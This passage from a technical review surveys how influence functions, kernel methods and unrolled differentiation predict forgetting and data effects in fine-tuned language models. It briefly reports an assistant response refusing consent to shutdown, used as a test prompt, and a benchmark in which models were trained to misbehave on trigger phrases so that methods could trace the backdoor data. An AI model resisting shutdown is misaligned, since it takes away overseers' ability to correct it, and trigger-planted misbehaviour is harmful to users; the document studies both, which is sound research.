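- A representation method learns directly from past cases which pairs of examples interfere, and also takes into account how often the model forgot each example.

The researchers tested whether each method could identify the damaged examples among 3,600 from the models' original training tasks. Corrections damaged 1% to 10% of the examples the model had previously answered correctly. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for BART0 (400 million parameters) and FLAN-T5-Large (780 million).

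| Method | BART0, output layer only | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5, output layer only | FLAN-T5, LoRA | FLAN-T5, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 43.9 | 48.4 |
| Output-layer kernel | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Trained kernel | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Representation method | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |

When only the output layer was trained, the output-layer kernel beat the frequency baseline on both models without learning from any past cases. It did much worse than the baseline when the corrections changed the whole network. This kernel leaves out the gradients of every other layer, and the result doesn't separate the error from that omission from any error caused by changing features, so it doesn't show that the full kernel would have failed.

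Both kernel methods also need the change in logits on the corrected example, so they can predict forgetting only after the correction. They make it unnecessary to check thousands of other examples, but the model must still be trained.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, forecast forgetting without training on the new task. They apply kernel regression to the new task's data and calculate how the fitted change would affect outputs on an old task. If only a linear output layer is trained, with squared-error loss, the features stay fixed and the formula is exact. In tests with three frozen image networks, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was at least about 0.99, and the small gap came from incomplete training.

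Hidekel and Raviv also tested whether the overall size of the kernel between two tasks could predict how much a network would forget. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.88. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was only 0.36, which they attribute to larger departures from kernel behaviour.

### Learning from past forgetting

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), Jin and Ren moved from single corrections to full fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned separate copies of the language models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on each of 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 pretraining documents. The results form a table with one row per task and one column per document.

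Gradients were almost useless for predicting how much fine-tuning on a given task would make the model forget a given document. In OLMo-1B, the product of the task's gradient and the document's gradient had a correlation of 0.061 with actual forgetting. Replacing the task's gradient with the actual change in weights after fine-tuning gave a correlation of −0.003. Errors in predicting the final weights can't explain this second result, because the calculation used the actual final weights.

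However, both calculations compressed the gradients with random projections, which can introduce errors larger than the inner product of two nearly perpendicular vectors. Forgetting here also means a rise in pretraining loss, which is hard to predict to first order because its average gradient is near zero.

Random variation in training is unlikely to be the main reason the gradient products failed to predict forgetting. When Jin and Ren repeated fine-tuning of OLMo-7B on eight tasks with a different random seed, the two sets of forgetting scores had a correlation of 0.94, so the forgetting was largely reproducible.

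Much simpler patterns did better. Multiplying one number for each task by one number for each document explained more than half of the variation in the table. This amounts to assuming that the same documents are always the most vulnerable and that tasks differ only in how much forgetting they cause. With three numbers for each task and each document, the fit explained at least 69%.

To predict what a model would forget when fine-tuned on a new task, the researchers fine-tuned it, measured forgetting on 30 examples, and estimated the rest from patterns in earlier runs. They tested this on OLMo-7B-Instruct, trying to identify examples that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but got wrong afterward. The best method, matrix factorization, scored an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing.

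Most of this accuracy came from knowing which examples were easily forgotten regardless of the task. A baseline that added one score for the task to one for the example reached 55.8. On kinds of task absent from the earlier runs, it scored 43.6, compared with 42.9 for matrix factorization. Learned associations between particular tasks and examples helped more in MPT-7B, where they cut the error in predicted loss changes by 22% on familiar kinds of task and 30% on new ones.

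Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into fine-tuning. Choosing the examples that matrix factorization predicted would be forgotten usually worked better than choosing at random, but choosing by gradient product did not.

The approach needs results from many earlier runs of the same model, and usually a trial run on the new task. A version that measured the 30 examples after 10% of training avoided the trial run but was less accurate. The patterns may also be harder to use in more capable models. With three numbers per task and document, the fit explained over 88% of the variation in forgetting for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% for OLMo-7B and about 65% for the newer OLMo2 models.

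## What do influence functions predict in a fine-tuned network?

Influence functions predict fairly accurately how a trained network would respond to a small adjustment that keeps its weights and its other predictions close to their current values. They are much less accurate at their original purpose, predicting how the network would differ if it had been trained without a particular example. In language models, high influence scores often identify relevant training data, but there is little evidence that the size of a score matches the size of the example's effect.

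### The classical formula

Let J(w) be the average loss over N training examples and w* the weights that minimize it. To estimate the effect of removing an example z, reduce its weight in the average by a small amount ε and work out how far the minimum moves. The new minimum w(ε) minimizes J(w) − ε · L(z; w), where L(z; w) is the loss on z, so the gradient there is zero:

∇J(w(ε)) − ε · ∇L(z; w(ε)) = 0

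Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H · dw/dε = ∇L(z; w*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. Every example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to 1/N. To first order, the output f on a test input then changes by

(1/N) · ∇f(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; w*)

The inverse Hessian appears between the test gradient and the training gradient, and it divides the movement in each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Removing z therefore hardly moves the weights in directions where the other examples make the curvature high.

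Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its prediction for every input, and the loss is half the squared error. If ten training values average 5, training sets the weight to 5. One of the values is 14, so its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this value will lower the prediction by 9/10, or 0.9. The other nine values average 4, so the prediction actually falls by 1.

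The more data is removed, the more the formula underestimates the effect. In this model, removing half the data changes the prediction by twice the formula's estimate. The features never change here, so the whole error comes from extrapolating a derivative to a large change in the data.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum, that there is only one, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but large networks usually don't, because many different weight settings fit the data equally well, developers stop training early, and H often has zero or negative eigenvalues.

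Researchers change the formula in two ways to make it computable. The first, damping, adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian H. With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 is almost unaffected, but in a direction with curvature 0.001 the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 10. The second replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs and so treats the features as fixed. For the usual convex losses, G has no negative eigenvalues.

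Even then, inverting a matrix with one row per weight is infeasible for a large network. The standard alternative, an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, approximates the product of the inverse matrix and a gradient. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

### Early tests against retraining

Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017, reported that the estimates matched retraining well on a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held more widely. They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of 150 flowers. After 60,000 training steps, they removed one example at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained weights. They compared the measured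 changes in loss on one hard test flower with the influence estimates.

Basu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between influence estimates and retraining results when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, and fell considerably in networks with eight layers. Approximating the inverse Hessian made the Iris results only slightly worse, so they attributed much of the error to the first-order expansion. But they also found that retraining results on ImageNet, a large image dataset, were noisy, which makes them a doubtful standard for judging the estimates.

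In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that the retraining procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times per setting and found that width and depth had no significant effect. On a larger network trained on handwritten digits, the test loss jumped during retraining, a sign that the weights had left the minimum where the formula applies.

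Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer in their Iris experiment, so the features feeding it couldn't change. This made the test easier than one in which the whole network can adapt. They also found poor correlations in larger networks, as Basu and colleagues had.

### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. They did this by changing the retraining problem one step at a time until it became the problem the influence formula solves.

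| Part of the gap | The two results it compares |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the original starting weights, and retraining from the trained weights |
| Proximity gap | Retraining from the trained weights without and with a penalty on moving away from them |
| Non-convergence gap | Keeping the original training loss, and replacing it with a penalty on changing the model's current predictions |
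| Linearization error | Solving the resulting problem with the real network, and with its linear expansion and a quadratic loss |
| Solver error | The exact solution of the linear problem, and the approximation that an algorithm such as LiSSA finds |

The warm-start gap exists because a large network has many solutions, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalizing the squared distance from the trained weights. The non-convergence gap arises because retraining a model that has not converged also trains it for longer, which can change its predictions even if the removed example had no effect.

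The linearization error here compares two solutions that can have different weights, so it isn't the same quantity as the error of a linear expansion at the weights a real run reached.

For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each of the five parts as the average distance between outputs on the training data. In logistic regression, all of them were small. In neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest, and in most of these networks the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. This held for image classifiers, regression networks, an autoencoder and a two-layer transformer language model.

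The transformer result is the closest to fine-tuning because the researchers stopped training after ten epochs to avoid overfitting, and developers also commonly stop fine-tuning before the loss reaches a minimum. Non-convergence was the largest source of disagreement in the transformer, so it is likely to cause disagreement in fine-tuned networks too.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the linearization error fell as the network got wider. Kernel theory predicts this, but it differs from what Basu and colleagues reported. The error rose sharply as the researchers removed more of the training data, and the warm-start gap grew too. A method that works for removing one example may therefore fail for removing a large group.

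### The proximal Bregman response function

The problem that influence functions approximately solve is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained weights w_T, whether or not training has converged, and finds the weights that solve

minimize over w: (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ; w), f(xᵢ; w_T)) − ε · L(z; w) + (λ/2) · ‖w − w_T‖²

The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, which partly undoes what the model learned from z. With ε = 1/N, this approximates removing the example. The last term penalizes changes to the weights, with its strength set by the damping constant λ.

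The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. For a current prediction y_T and a new prediction y, the Bregman divergence is

D(y, y_T) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y_T) − ℓ′(y_T) · (y − y_T)

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the prediction. It measures how far the loss lies above its tangent line at the current prediction. For half the squared error, D is simply ½(y − y_T)², and the original target drops out. For the logarithmic loss, the penalty has the same effect as training the model on its own current probabilities instead of the real labels.

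Replacing the labels in this way removes the effect of training for longer. Suppose training in the one-weight example stops early, at 4 instead of 5. If a developer removes the value 14 and trains to convergence, the model stays at 4, the average of the other nine values. The removal cancels the rise to 5 that further training would have produced, so it appears to have no effect. With no penalty on the weights, the PBRF drops by 1.11, from 4 to 2.89, and the influence estimate is a drop of 1.

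At ε = 0, the solution is always w_T, and its rate of change with ε is (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z; w_T), where I is the identity matrix. The divergence has zero slope at the current predictions, so the terms containing second derivatives of the outputs are zero and G is exact here. Changes in the features therefore cause error only when an example's weight changes by a finite, rather than infinitesimal, amount.

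Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with all three alternatives, using networks trained on handwritten digits. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation.

| Network | PBRF | Retrained from trained weights | Retrained from original start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
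| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

Influence functions' predictions match the PBRF closely, although LeNet's much lower Spearman correlation suggests that a few large effects account for much of its Pearson correlation. The predictions match retraining poorly from either starting point. With only 20 removals per network, correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction could easily arise by chance, so most of the retraining correlations can't be distinguished from zero. Random variation in training can also hide the small effect of removing one example.

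Bae and colleagues found that influence functions predict well the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the network close to its current weights and predictions. Their work did not make the formula any better at predicting the effect of retraining.

They argue that this is often the more useful outcome. Someone looking for mislabelled data doesn't need to know exactly how a retrained model would behave, and doesn't care about the effects of extra training. This is a good defence for such uses, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether a model would still be unsafe if it had never seen certain documents. The answer depends on the whole course of training, including any large changes that the two penalties suppress.

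### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the anchored version to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They replaced LiSSA with an approximation of G called EK-FAC, which they needed to compute only once per model. It works in three steps:

1. Treat each layer's weights separately and ignore curvature that links different layers.
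2. Within a layer, approximate G using two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have a million each.
3. Keep the directions that these matrices identify, but measure the curvature along each direction again using the layer's complete gradients.

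The other obstacle was that computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining dataset would take as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues instead searched a sample, usually of at least 10 million sequences. They compressed the gradients for many test prompts so they could compare each training gradient with all of them at once.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not against retraining. For small regression and image networks, it compared estimates for 500 training examples with PBRF solutions. For an 810-million-parameter language model, it made the same comparison on five prompts, approximating the PBRF with many steps of Adam. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain product of gradients. The 52-billion-parameter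 results therefore depend on EK-FAC remaining accurate at a scale where the paper did not test it.

Those results still indicate what the scores pick out. In response to one prompt, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the highest-scoring sequences shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene about leaving behind a lonely computer, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

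An influence score of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence should raise the log-probability of the response by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, which suggests that the responses depended on many sequences rather than a few. The researchers did not check the size of these effects by adding sequences and retraining.

Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss some important changes, including the formation of complex circuits and wholesale rearrangements of internal representations. They studied only pretrained models, although some of their test responses came from a fine-tuned assistant. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron weights, which make up most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention weights as fixed.

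### Tests on fine-tuned language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested influence scores on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b after fine-tuning with LoRA. It compared LiSSA, DataInf (a faster method) and a plain gradient product. The baseline was RepSim, which ignores gradients and finds training examples whose internal representations resemble those of the test prompt.

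In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and tried to trace harmful responses back to the harmful examples. In another, they tried to match each test prompt to training examples of the same category. In the last, they trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, then looked for training examples with the same trigger. The table shows how often each method ranked an example of the expected kind first for Llama2-7b.

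| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 categories | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence changes, 10 categories | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
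| Five trigger phrases | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

Influence functions did particularly badly when 20 of the 250 training examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a mixed dataset raised the share of harmful requests that Llama2-7b answered from 0.24% to 90.48%, so the harmful examples clearly affected the model. Choosing a training example at random would have found a harmful one 8% of the time, but the gradient product and LiSSA almost never did. They did somewhat better on Mistral-7b, at 10% to 21%, compared with 96% for RepSim.

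Li and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that damping overwhelms the curvature, so the inverse matrix is close to a multiple of the identity and the influence score reduces to a gradient product. The almost identical results for LiSSA and the gradient product support this. The paper's theoretical argument is weaker because it relies on the Hessian having low rank. Damping hides curvature only in directions where λ is much larger than the curvature, and a low-rank matrix can still have large curvature in the few directions that matter most to the training data.

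They also blame uncertain convergence, because the accuracy of the gradient-based methods varied from checkpoint to checkpoint while RepSim stayed accurate. Their remaining explanation is that changes in weights don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama2-7b's weights by a distance of about 0.13, but only harmful fine-tuning made it unsafe. However, an influence function also uses the direction in which the weights move, which this comparison leaves out.

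The benchmark is also limited by its assumption that the most influential examples are those of the same kind as the test prompt. As a partial check, the researchers fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better models on the emotion and sentence-change tasks, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. But the researchers did not remove individual examples and compare the measured effects with the scores.

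In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) measured the effect of single examples directly. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on one example at a time and recorded how the loss changed on other statements. For plain gradient descent, the first-order forecast is symmetric, so training on A should change the loss on B by as much as training on B changes the loss on A.

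Matelsky and colleagues found approximate symmetry in a small image network but generally not in Phi-3. The asymmetry didn't follow the logic of the statements. Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made the model equally likely to produce the right and wrong conclusions about A and C. Adam's early-training kernel is asymmetric even when the features are fixed, so asymmetry alone doesn't prove that the features moved. Measurements like these could test the size of gradient-based scores, but the paper uses them to study generalization.

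### Retraining without the highest-scoring data

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested influence scores with controlled retraining. Both trained small language models from scratch, so they provide only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues studied how models learn 15 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between "patients" and "themselves", in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to estimate each training sentence's effect on the margin between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of test sentences. They set aside sentences that directly contained the phenomenon and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained with the same starting weights and data order.

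For every phenomenon in all five models, removing the sentences selected for that phenomenon lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effects were specific, since removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

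This is strong evidence that high scores can identify data that matters in retraining. It is consistent with the poor results for single examples, because a group of 60,000 sentences has an effect large enough to stand out from training noise, and the group can be well chosen even if many individual scores are wrong.

Dai and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. Removing the same number of sentences tended to do more harm on phenomena where the original model was weaker. Across the 15 phenomena, the Spearman correlation between original accuracy and extra loss was −0.78.

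In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model with all the sentences they could find that contained a chosen grammatical phenomenon or fact, and one without them. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the phenomenon or fact. The models used GPT-2 architectures, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

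The best scores for grammar varied widely. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target for "there are" constructions with quantifiers, but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the best score was 35%. BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other targets. These figures come from comparing each sentence's influence on a correct statement with its influence on an incorrect one, which requires knowing the right answer in advance.

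Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the test question. For facts about two entities, such as Paris and France, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of them. Some of these may have helped the model learn the fact, since Dai and colleagues found that sentences without a target phenomenon can matter. A low share of exact matches therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

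The choice of approximation mattered more for Sindlinger and colleagues than for Li and colleagues. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, performed best on all four grammatical phenomena, and the plain gradient product consistently performed worst. The poor results after LoRA fine-tuning may therefore be due to the curvature approximations used as well as the underlying formula. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so their comparison doesn't account for variation between runs.

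### Relevant data and the size of an effect

These results support using influence scores to decide which data to inspect, preferably alongside a search based on words or representations, which takes less compute. Using the scores to forecast the size of an effect is harder to justify, even apart from their poor match with the results of retraining one example at a time.

The size of an influence score can depend on the damping term λ, which researchers choose partly to keep the calculation stable and which has no counterpart in the real training run. In a direction with curvature 0.001, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.05 almost doubles the predicted movement of the weights. In the converged one-weight example, a λ of 1 would cut the estimated fall from 0.9 to 0.45, although the real fall would still be 1.

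Both autumn 2026 studies also normalize their scores so that examples with large gradients don't dominate the ranking. This can improve a search for relevant data, but it discards information about how far each example would move the model, so adding up the normalized scores does not give a predicted change in the output.

The PBRF could in principle forecast a future run, because it can start from the pretrained weights and take its extra examples from the new dataset. But fine-tuning applies many updates from many examples, and Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rises sharply as the change to the data grows. Ordinary fine-tuning also has no penalty that ties the model to its old predictions. Metagradients, which differentiate through the training run itself, don't use this penalty or assume that training has converged to an optimum, but computing them requires carrying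 out the run.

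## What does differentiating through the training run recover?

Differentiating through a training run recovers most of the accuracy that influence functions lose, at least for small changes to the data. The exact version can predict how a fine-tuned language model's losses would change without a random 1% of the training examples. Its predictions have had rank correlations of 0.97 or more with the results of retraining. The method accounts for how the features change during training, but it requires a finished run. It can therefore help explain or edit a run, but it can't forecast one from the pretrained weights.

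### How an effect passes through later steps

Suppose that one training example gets slightly more weight than usual at a single step of SGD. This shifts the model's weights by a small amount, δ. The next step computes its gradient at the shifted weights, so it moves them slightly differently. To first order, the shift after that step is

(I − ηH) · δ

where η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the training loss at that step. Every later step multiplies the shift by another factor of this kind.

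In a direction with constant curvature, each training step multiplies the shift in the weights by 1 − (learning rate × curvature). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step keeps 80% of the shift, and 11% is left after ten steps. The loss curves upward in this direction, so later steps pull the weights back towards the path they would have taken without the shift. With a curvature of −2, the loss curves downward, and the shift grows by 20% per step to 6.2 times its original size after ten steps. A score based on a single step would give the effect a size of 1 in both cases.

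The Hessian also accounts for changes in the features. It is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the features as fixed, and a second matrix that depends on how the features change. Take the two-weight network with output u·v and a target of 3, and suppose both weights equal s. The curvature in the direction that raises them together is

2s² + (s² − 3) = 3s² − 3

The 2s² comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix and the s² − 3 from feature change. When both weights are 0.5, the curvature is −2.25, so the effect of a small push that raises them grows. Larger weights give a larger kernel, which makes the pushed network learn faster than the unpushed one. Once the weights pass 1, the curvature is positive and the effect of the push fades as training approaches its target. The Gauss-Newton part is positive throughout, so using it alone would wrongly predict that the effect fades from the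 start.

An example z can affect the model at every step that uses it. For batches of one example, the total effect on an output f per unit of extra weight on z is

−Σₖ ηₖ · ∇f(w_T)ᵀ · Jₖ · ∇L(z; wₖ)

The sum runs over the steps that use z, and Jₖ is the product of the factors for all steps after step k. This formula is exact for SGD, but evaluating it for a large network takes a lot of computation and memory.

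### TracIn and SGD-influence

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up one-step gradient products at checkpoints saved during training:

Σₖ ηₖ · ∇f(wₖ) · ∇L(z; wₖ)

It recomputes both gradients at each checkpoint, so it uses the current features and loss derivatives instead of those at the pretrained weights. But it leaves out Jₖ, so it assumes that later steps don't change the effect of earlier ones.

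TracIn therefore estimates how much an example contributed to the run that took place, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose the training data contains two copies of the same example, and fitting them raises an output from 0 to 1. TracIn attributes half of this increase to each copy. If a developer removed one copy, enough training on the other would still bring the output close to 1. The full formula captures this because it includes how later steps on the remaining copy shrink the effect of the removal.

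Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used the product formula itself. Their method, SGD-influence, retraces the steps of SGD using the intermediate models from the run. Unlike the classical influence function, it doesn't need a convex loss or a model that has reached its optimum. They used it to find harmful training images, and classifiers trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 improved when those images were removed.

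Storing every intermediate model is impractical for large networks. Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no earlier exact calculation on a model with more than 300,000 parameters when they wrote *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). For larger models, researchers had applied the formula only to the last epoch, which misses any effect an example had earlier in training.

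### SOURCE: averaging over parts of the run

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, approximates the product formula using a few checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and uses the average gradient, curvature and learning rate within each. In their main experiments, they used six checkpoints and three segments, for the early, middle and late parts of training.

Averaging replaces the long product with a simple formula. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies any earlier effect by exp(−ηKσ). An example's own gradient in that segment has its effect multiplied by

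(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, SOURCE's multipliers are similar to those of an influence function with a damping constant of 0.1. Both limit an example's effect in flat directions. SOURCE does so because 100 steps are too few for training to produce the full effect in those directions.

Bae and colleagues show that SOURCE with one segment is approximately an influence function with a damping constant of 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the length of the run. Researchers otherwise have to choose this constant by hand.

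The tests of SOURCE used models retrained on random halves of the training data, with results averaged over several random seeds, to calculate the LDS. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE did better than every baseline on BERT fine-tuned for text classification and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The baselines were TracIn, influence functions with EK-FAC, a comparison of internal representations and, for BERT only, TRAK. The table gives scores for a small image classifier trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The last column shows the average of scores from ten trained models, except for TRAK, which combines them in its own way. The table also includes HYDRA, a 2021 method whose fast version sets every Hessian in the product formula to zero.

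| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The low scores for HYDRA and TracIn suggest that following the training run is not enough if a method ignores how later steps change each effect. Influence functions did better using only the final model because they include curvature.

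That ranking changed when Bae and colleagues stopped training after only three epochs, with random labels on 30% of the clothing pictures. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. This matters for fine-tuning, which often stops early too.

SOURCE can also separate stages of training. In one test, the researchers trained a network on digits rotated by four different angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth. They asked how removing first-stage images would affect the final model's output on second-stage images. Influence functions can't represent the order of the stages, so the researchers combined both into one dataset for that method. SOURCE carries the first-stage effects through the second stage and did better than the baselines. The same calculation could in principle estimate how pretraining data affects a model after fine-tuning, but the researchers tested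 it only on image networks.

SOURCE's main drawback for studying feature change is that it uses EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. The curvature in SOURCE is therefore never negative. This keeps the calculation stable but means later steps can only preserve or shrink an effect. In the earlier example with a curvature of −2, SOURCE could give at most 1 instead of 6.2. It uses the features at several checkpoints, but it leaves out the part of the Hessian that describes how a small shift in the weights changes those features.

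Part of SOURCE's remaining error is numerical. ASTRA, introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), starts from the EK-FAC solution and refines it with a few hundred further iterations. It improved the LDS of both influence functions and SOURCE in most settings, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The largest gain was for influence functions on a convolutional image network, where combining several models gave an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. Directions with low curvature turned out to be important, and iterative methods resolve these most slowly. However, ASTRA still uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it can't recover effects that grow because the features change.

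### MAGIC: the exact derivative

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates the derivative without averaging the curvature or leaving out any part of the Hessian. It gives every training example a weight of 1 in the loss and finds the metagradient, which is the derivative of the trained model's output with respect to all these weights. It works as follows:

1. Train the model once, with a fixed random seed and data order.
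2. Compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the final weights.
3. Go back through the run one step at a time. At each step, restore the model and its batch, calculate how the examples in the batch affected the output through that step, and pass the gradient back to the previous step.
4. Add up each example's contributions over the run.

A single backward pass through the training run gives the effects of all the training examples on one output. The REPLAY algorithm makes this practical by storing only a few intermediate states and recomputing the others. The number of stored states grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. MAGIC also differentiates through the optimizer, including Adam's running averages.

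MAGIC predicts the result of removing some examples by subtracting their metagradient entries from the output of the original run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested these predictions by retraining with the same seed and data order but without a random subset of the data. In one test, they used LoRA to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B on roughly 300,000 instruction-following examples. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation between predicted and actual losses on 32 exam questions averaged 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. For an image network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the baselines.

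On the plotted test examples, MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size without rescaling, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee.

The fixed seed makes these scores hard to compare with those for SOURCE. It removes training noise, so a perfect method could score 1. It also puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because they estimate an average effect over many possible runs, while the test measures the effect in one particular run. Even so, a score no better than chance is a poor result for methods that people use to study individual models. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds to estimate the average effect too, which would multiply the compute required.

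MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the model's output is not exactly linear in the example weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. The fine-tuned model thus responded almost linearly to small random changes in its data. Its outputs may still have been nonlinear in the model's parameters, since the metagradient already accounts for curvature along the run.

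Random removals are also milder than many changes a developer might want to make. Two random 5% samples contain similar material, and the effects of the helpful and harmful examples in each partly cancel. Removing all the insecure code from a dataset could have effects that all point the same way and move the model much further from the original run. None of these experiments tested exact metagradients on such a removal.

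### Why training must be smooth

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same over the planned change. If giving an example 1% more weight raises an output by 0.01, 2% more should raise it by about 0.02. Ilyas and Engstrom call training smooth if small changes to the example weights cause only small changes in the metagradient. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Their outputs can jump up and down as an example's weight changes, so the slope at one weight is a poor predictor of the output at a nearby weight.

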